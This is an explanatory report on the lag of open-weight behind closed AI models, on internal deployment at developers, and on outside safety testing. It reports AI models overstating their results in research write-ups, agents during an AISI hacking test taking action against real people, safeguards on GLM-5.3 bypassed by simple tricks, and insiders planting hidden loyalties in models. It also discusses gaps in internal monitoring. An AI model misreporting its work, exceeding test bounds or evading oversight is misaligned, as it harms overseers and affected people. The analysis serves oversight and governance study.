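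The result depends on what "clearly better" means. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times, each time drawing a random sample of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but their margins of error overlap heavily, so the two might count as equals under a generous rule. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

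In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, with a gap of about 7 points. By this measure they have since fallen slightly further behind, although the earlier average covered almost three years and the later one only five months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, from December 2026. It uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because the index's scores are comparable over time. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier.

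The lag of open-weight models grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one, and then it drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. An average over several months, such as Epoch's, smooths out these changes, while a measurement taken on a launch day shows the lag at its shortest.

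The calculation also starts from the day the public got each closed model. Users of American open-weight models waited 175 days after Fable 5's release for Ergo. Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview for 105 days when Fable 5 came out, so those users were roughly nine months behind the staff, if the two Claude models are treated as equals.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train a model on published benchmark questions, or on close imitations of them, which raises its score more than its general ability. Private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see, are harder to prepare for. On a set of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private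 tests, so the ECI may understate the lag. However, some of the difference may be measurement error. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting services to keep their questions secret, and faults in a service's software can lower a model's score.

Even a high score on fresh tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, could score higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, but people at SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for their daily work. The choice of index also matters. K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index that Raschka used, but Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October that Artificial Analysis's other main index put it two points ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

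The lag also differs by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, compared with four months on the ECI. For hacking, estimates range from four to seven months, even for closely related models.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a particular kind of flaw, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a long plan going. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The lag of four to seven months was shorter than the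 six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for hacking, with GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. In overall ability, GLM-5.2 matched only GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so by CAISI's tests the lag was shorter for hacking. Epoch found a longer lag for hacking than for overall ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on a version of the ECI made up of hacking tests.

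A likely reason is that both governments matched GLM-5.2 with a model from February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made hacking ability jump in April. The next open-weight model had to improve more to reach the new frontier. AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump as quickly. A short lag behind an older model is also weak evidence about the gap to the newest ones. In its full assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

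A single ability can spread sooner than these averages suggest. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. The two models may still differ in how often they succeed and how hard a target they can exploit. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while Anthropic was still blocking some cybersecurity work on its public models. People who download models may therefore have got this ability before Anthropic's ordinary paying customers did.

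Researchers disagree about which closed model to measure open-weight models against. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and ask how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. It took 8.5 months for the reasoning models that began with o1, and 4.8 months for the models since late 2025 that work as agents on long tasks. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But closed models kept improving during those months. By the time Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 6 points ahead of Kimi on the ECI. Open-weight developers can therefore match the first model of each era faster without getting any closer to the leading closed model.

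Predictions based on a shrinking lag deserve caution for the same reason. In the post *Prediction*, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the trend and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### What a nine-week hold is worth

Epoch's averages allow a rough, purely illustrative estimate of the capability gap that a delay creates. A gap of 8 points and a lag of four months imply that the frontier gains 2 points a month. The hold between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 lasted nine weeks, or about 2.1 months. Staff and partners would then have been ahead of the public by

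2 points a month × 2.1 months ≈ 4 points.

If progress inside the developer doubled and the hold stayed the same length, the gap would be

4 points a month × 2.1 months ≈ 8 points.

The public would then be as far behind the company's staff as open-weight models were behind closed ones in early 2026. If progress outside the company stayed at 2 points a month, rivals would need four months to make up those 8 points, and the company would have made further progress by then.

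A rate of 2 points a month is probably too high. The closed frontier rose about 1 point a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (158.2). The 2-point rate is higher partly because Epoch's generous rule for catching up shortens the lag. With the strict lag of six months, the same 8 points imply 1.3 points a month. At 1 point a month, the nine-week hold produces a gap of about 2 points, or 4 if progress inside the company is twice as fast.

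The calculation also assumes that progress is smooth and that every point is equally useful. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend, so the gap during that hold was probably larger than an average rate suggests. A model can gain 4 points by getting somewhat better at everything, or by learning to break into operating systems while improving little elsewhere. A general index would show these gains as equal, although the second matters far more in a struggle for power.

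### Models that nobody announces

All of these measurements cover only models that outsiders know about. Epoch gives a model an ECI score only if it has enough public benchmark results, and notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. Epoch's data lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which became public knowledge on 8 May 2026, as an unreleased system with no score. A model that its developer has never mentioned is not in the data. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

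Outsiders get some clues about the models companies use internally. Shlegeris hears rumours from company staff, and word of Q* got out long before o1 was released. He also mentions California's SB 53, which requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. But none of this gives researchers scores they can compare with those of public models.

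The known waits are also a biased sample, because outsiders can measure a wait only after the model is released. An average leaves out models that staff are still using privately or that the company will replace without releasing, and these probably include some with the longest waits. For example, if a company used a model internally for a year, then replaced it with a better one that it released within a week, outsiders who knew only of the second model would record a lag of seven days.

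## Developer staff and leadership

Usually, only a developer's own staff can use a model it has not disclosed. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was unreleased. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, refers to it only as "Model 2" and rates it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Whether such a model gives anyone power depends on which staff can use it and whether anybody would notice if they misused it.

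### Use, research and testing

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as letting only the organisation that developed an AI system access or use it. Taken literally, that includes a safety tester checking whether a new model will explain how to make nerve gas. It leaves out an engineer who uses a publicly released model with special permissions, since the model isn't exclusive to the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models from theft and misuse, includes the engineer because its definition covers released models that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access to company systems or weaker filters.

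A better dividing line is the one Stix and colleagues draw between having access to a model and putting it to productive use. Productive use ranges from helping with an employee's own tasks, through handling part of a project, to working as a virtual employee or replacing a whole team. In each case, someone relies on the output for a purpose other than learning about the model. A researcher studies a model to understand it, and a safety tester examines it to find out whether it is dangerous. Both could delete everything the model wrote once they had recorded their results, but an engineer who asked it for a working program would still need the program.

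If an unreleased model writes code for its successor and engineers train the successor with that code, they have deployed the model internally. The company would correctly call this research, but the model is doing the research rather than being studied. If testers instead give the model a sealed copy of the training software and ask it to make the software faster, solely to find out whether it can, they are running a test. The test becomes deployment when an engineer copies the improvement into the real software. The model does nothing new at that point and may not be running, so someone who monitors only the model would miss the change.

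Ordinary work can also serve as testing. Stix and colleagues expect companies to learn much of what their models can do by using them, and to discover some of the dangers only after something has gone wrong. Anthropic now reviews models before deploying them internally, a practice it began with Mythos Preview.

The distinction matters because a model used for a company's internal work needs access to the company's real systems. A tester can use a sealed copy, but a model that reviews the company's code has to read the methods that competitors would most like to steal. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that future internal models will also have permission to change the code and run experiments, because they would be much less useful without it.

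### Who can use what

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about what permissions companies gave their internal models or whether companies opened new models to staff in stages. They could only describe possible arrangements. Company-wide access may include contractors. If a company limits a model to certain teams, it might choose them by expertise, seniority or security clearance. If it limits the model to its leaders, it might exclude even the board. AI systems can also be users, and could eventually be the only ones.

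Companies have since revealed more, though mainly about the kinds of model they keep and less about who may use them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes several kinds, which suit different jobs:

- Safety researchers and testers use helpful-only models. They also build "model organisms", models that they deliberately train to cheat or deceive so that they can study the behaviour.
- Engineers and researchers use infrastructure models, which the company builds for its own work and never expects to sell. Some help with AI research, and others watch for dangerous behaviour by other models.
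- Security specialists may use versions with more hacking skill or fewer refusals. Testers sometimes train a model further on dangerous material, such as biological data, to find out how much harm it could do in the wrong hands.

Policy, legal and sales staff have no obvious need for any of these, although they may get the ordinary version early.

Some researchers may be able to make their own versions of a model. Stix and colleagues cite an account suggesting that some companies let staff fine-tune models before safety training, and that the resulting versions are hard to track. A colleague could then build on one of these versions without checking what its maker had put into it. Changing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, takes even less skill. An employee free to edit the prompt might instruct the model to favour that employee's interests.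 Stix and colleagues also mention reports, which an engineer at xAI seemed to confirm, that the system prompt of the chatbot Grok 3 once included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

An executive's access depends more on authority than on technical permissions. A chief executive who has never written code can tell someone with access to a helpful-only model to use it. Stix and colleagues include boards, but not investors, in their list of user groups. An investor with a board seat might still see or use a model before any customer does.

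Permission to use a model is also much more useful to someone with the chips to run many copies. A researcher who is allowed to start ten thousand agents is effectively in a higher tier than a colleague who has the same model permissions but can start only ten. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies, that Anthropic uses massive amounts of computing power to speed up its own research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business. Company totals don't show how much computing power any one employee can use.

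Written rules on internal use are patchy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached a "Critical" level of danger or that OpenAI forecasts will do so, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that a model just below that level can still be riskier than any model on sale, and that a company may never test the variants its researchers make for small experiments. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had added a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

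### How internal use can widen a lead

In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a summary from the think tank IAPS, Acharya and Delaney call these unreleased models America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability. Their argument rests partly on a loop in which models help build better models.

Engineers give an unreleased model some of the work of building its successor, such as sorting training data, writing code or running experiments. This speeds up the work, and staff get the successor first and use it to build the next model. If the company sells each model months later, or never, its researchers always have a better assistant than anyone outside. Acharya and Delaney warn that a security failure could spread through this loop, because a model that someone has tampered with may help to write the next one.

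Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speed-up with an invented company. They start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. They then suppose that AI research assistants raise the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9. The time *t*, in years, that the company needs to make what used to be a year's progress is given by

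9^*t* = 3, so *t* = ½.

The yearly improvement has risen from threefold to ninefold. The company is moving only twice as fast, because a ninefold improvement is two threefold improvements in a row, each of which now takes six months instead of a year.

A faster pace widens the lead only if rivals don't speed up as well. Suppose two companies start level and each gains 1 point a month on some test. If only one doubles its pace, it is 12 points ahead after a year, and the other needs another year at its old pace to reach the same score. Rivals also have their own models, and may be able to buy access to the leader's released ones. The leader's research advantage is therefore the difference between its internal model and the best one its rivals can use, which may be much smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it.

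The parts of the job that AI does not speed up also limit the gain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became the bottleneck. The company cited Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose writing code is half of the work and becomes eight times faster. The whole job then goes about 1.8 times faster, and even if the code appeared instantly, the job would go only twice as fast. The company could remove the bottleneck by letting AI review the code too, but then fewer people would be in a position to notice that something was wrong.

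Outsiders might not notice the speed-up either. Stix and colleagues argue that if it comes mainly from better algorithms, the company won't need the new data centres that usually reveal a large advance.

### Is AI already speeding up research?

The most dramatic figures are about code. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's engineers shipped an average of eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's products and systems. For the third quarter, Anthropic gave a figure of over 45 times the 2024 level in a securities filing, and Claude's share passed 90% in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). If the eightfold and 45-fold figures measure the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter.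 Research is unlikely to have sped up nearly as much, because engineers with an AI assistant may produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research more directly, estimating in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it is weak evidence for the exact share, but the rating method alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Public tests show gains in related skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one benchmark in 2024, and nearly all fifteen months later.

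The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Its staff examined Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

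Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another explanation is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

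Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the effects are additive, Anthropic without AI would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. The 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, but the public has to take the most important evidence on trust.

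Anthropic was less certain in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

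Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited extra computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The situation may have changed in those few weeks, or he may have been using a looser standard. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend.

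In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

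These results are more compatible than they first appear. A company could double its pace without AI having any original ideas, if its researchers had more ideas than they had time to try and AI tried them faster. On that reading, AI in autumn 2026 was speeding up work that people had thought of, and Epoch's test shows that its help did not extend to original ideas. Google's steady trend is also close to the bottom of METR's range. There is fairly good evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much weaker evidence of how much, and weaker evidence still that this was widening any company's lead. Google and OpenAI were still close to Anthropic at the end of 2026, but that could change, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

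### What internal monitoring would catch

Anthropic's August report describes several ways of monitoring and restricting the models its staff use. Automated systems review usage records afterwards, and classifiers block some actions as they happen. Models also work inside sandboxes, which limit what they can reach, and the company reviews changes to its code. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic also lets only approved programs run on some systems and limits how fast data can leave its network, so that nobody can copy the weights quickly.

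METR reviewed the part of that report on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

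The review covered misbehaviour by models, not misuse by people. Suppose an executive asks a helpful-only model which senators he could pressure into passing a law that would cripple a competitor, and the model tells him. Even a very good monitor for models acting against their users' wishes would not flag this, because the model did what he asked. The closest Anthropic's report comes to addressing misuse is its claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. That category would presumably include an employee who secretly trained a model to serve him, but not one who asked an obedient model for help.

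The review still has some bearing on human misuse, because the same records could show both what models do and what people do with them. If the monitoring misses some model behavior, it probably also misses some human misuse, particularly when people disguise their requests as ordinary work. Stronger monitoring would not fix this unless someone looked for human misuse in the records and was able to report a superior.

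Monitoring can also fail to run, and a safeguard can exist on paper for months without working. Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. In the part on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that the company had not noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the document. Neither case shows that anyone misused a model.

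### An ordinary employee

On 1 March 2026, a few days after Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff, an engineer there had a lead over outsiders, none of whom had a model known to be as good at hacking. Hacking ability is relevant to a struggle for power. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was more than seven weeks away, so the lead would last long enough for her to break into many systems.

She does not meet the other two conditions. The company can log what she does, and thousands of colleagues may have the same model and could use it to trace her. She also has no office, no troops and no organisation that would follow her. She could steal money or embarrass a politician, but she could not turn a successful attack into lasting control.

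Her access becomes more dangerous if she gives it to someone with the position she lacks, such as a foreign intelligence service. Companies are not well protected against this. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached the model through a contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier companies at roughly level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 security should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders acting alone, but not a capable state.

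### A small group of researchers

Unlike the engineer, five researchers who train the company's models can change the models themselves. They might keep a fine-tuned version that nobody else knows about. Stix and colleagues also describe an insider who makes small changes to training data or tests so that a hidden loyalty passes from each generation of models to the next. The group would then keep its advantage even after the public got the same model, because the public's copy would also be loyal to the group.

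Such a group faces weaker checks than the engineer does, especially if its members also design the tests that would expose them. Other teams also examine the models, but METR has doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which suggests that those teams could miss something. All five members would also have to keep the secret, possibly for years. Secrecy becomes easier as AI takes over more of the work, because a plot that needs five researchers today may later need only one.

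The researchers initially have no more position than the engineer, though they could gain it later if an army or a government came to depend on the company's models. So exclusive access alone does little for them. It is useful mainly for building secret loyalty into the models, and the danger then depends on where other people install them.

### A chief executive

Chief executives can influence almost every condition, including how long the lead lasts. They can delay a release, restrict a model to a few people, or order the company to use its computing power on a project of their own. Delay costs money, and it fails if a rival releases an equally good model, as OpenAI did 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Stix and colleagues think the income from selling models may eventually look small compared with what a company could gain by keeping them to itself. If so, companies would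 have less financial reason to release models just as the models became more useful for gaining power.

The people who check a chief executive mostly work for that executive, and may not want to question a request for a model without safeguards. The board can dismiss the executive if it learns of misuse in time, and employees can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. Outside evaluators can also help, but METR worked at Anthropic with the company's agreement, and Anthropic could redact its findings. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive who shares unrestricted access with a few trusted researchers and gradually moves from using it for company business to pursuing personal aims. Corporate abuses usually require many people and leave a paper trail, but with a capable enough model, this group could plan a campaign, write the messages and look for opponents' weaknesses while involving hardly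 anyone else.

What he can achieve depends on his position. He has money, lobbyists and customers in government, but no police or soldiers. He might want a law that makes it very expensive for new companies to train large models. He could ask an unreleased model to work out what each of the 535 members of Congress wants, which of them could persuade others, and which arguments his opponents will use. A lead of a few weeks might be enough, and to outsiders the work would look like ordinary lobbying. All five conditions could hold. If the law passed, it would protect his company long after everyone had the same model.

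To take control of a country, a developer's chief executive would need someone who commands its forces. He might offer a president private use of the model in return for protection from regulators and rivals. The president would then have both command of the forces and the lead in AI, and the chief executive would have some leverage over the president only while he could cut off access or supply something better.

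## Government testers and outside evaluators

Before selling a new model, a developer usually gives a few outsiders access to look for dangers. This testing access differs from operational use because testers want to learn about the model and do not rely on its output for anything else. A company's own safety tests differ from internal deployment in the same way.

Testing access is usually smaller than customer access. A few dozen people may have the model for a week or two, whereas a customer can give it to a whole workforce for as long as the contract lasts. Testers also generally work under rules on what they may keep and whom they may tell. These rules matter most for the distribution of power, because a test for a dangerous ability often produces something dangerous. To find out whether a model can write a working exploit, a tester has to get it to write one. If she passes the exploit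 to an intelligence agency that uses it, instead of recording the success and deleting the exploit, her government has used the model for hacking as well as testing it.

### The American testing body

The US government's main testing body has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

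CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024, and both agreements were continuing on updated terms in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

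Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers cannot find out what a model knows if it refuses every request. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Officials from across government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists convened by the centre. NIST's announcement included no rules on which agencies may keep the models' outputs.

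Some tests require access to government secrets. In Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN article from August 2026, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler gives the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on other evaluations. It must also guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which gives it a reason to want American models to look safe.

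The centre is small for the work it does. Gold puts its staff at about 30 and its annual funding at under $15 million, while ABC News puts the funding at $10 million, about an eighth of what the centre's British counterpart gets.

The White House had the May announcement deleted within days, on the grounds that it would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign, and then told CAISI to stop communicating with the public. According to Gold, CAISI could not even meet with other agencies, so it is unclear how much the TRAINS group could still do. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration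 finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September.

The pause had at least one exception. In July, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The assessment, which AISI's *Blog* lists among its 2026 tests, found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. One case is weak evidence, but the public gets a lopsided picture when a government publishes its rivals' poor results and withholds reports on its own companies' models.

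### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) still publishes much of what it finds. Its test of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a tester can do with a model that the public cannot use. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that testers directed the model to attack, gave it network access, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level exercises that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

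It failed at a second simulated attack, which targeted industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems along the way, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access to the network. But its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a user with a larger token budget could probably get more out of the model than the testers did, and an official who relied on the test report might underestimate it.

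A test can also affect people who have nothing to do with it. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during a hacking test. The model was Mythos 5, which nobody at AISI had meant to use operationally. Its actions included a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests.

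AISI depends on foreign companies for nearly everything it tests. This became a problem in September 2026, when Anthropic reportedly left it out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI was still cooperating. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, dated 3 September 2026, has sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it.

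The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that claim only if American authorities had already tested the model. By 11 October the administration had reversed course, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report in The Straits Times.

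### How long testers get

Developers disclose some testing times in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The table draws on quotations from these cards and from evaluators' reports, collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with Claude and spot-checked.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
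| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
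| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of that. GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first version four weeks (about 20 business days) before release and worked on it for three weeks. These cases may not be typical, since many system cards mention outside tests without giving their length. miclchen lists no times for Microsoft or xAI.

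A short test can still involve a lot of work, since fifty people working 40 hours each would supply 2,000 hours in a week. Quartz reports Anthropic's claim that the US government, AISI and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any subject. Yet within days of the launch, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw both models because it was worried about ways round their safeguards.

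Adding people also helps less when the testers must first design the test. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and similar behaviour, received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment.

### What private evaluators do not get

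Private evaluators have no authority over developers, so they get only the access a company offers, which is sometimes to an unfinished model. METR spent a week testing an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, so some of its findings may not have applied to the version OpenAI sold. Even after examining Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR could not publish much of its best evidence.

Testers without a special arrangement get the same version as any other customer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several could not fully evaluate Fable 5. The public model refused some of their questions and rerouted others to Opus 4.8, so even professionals could not easily tell which model had answered. Some testers also withheld their own questions because of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

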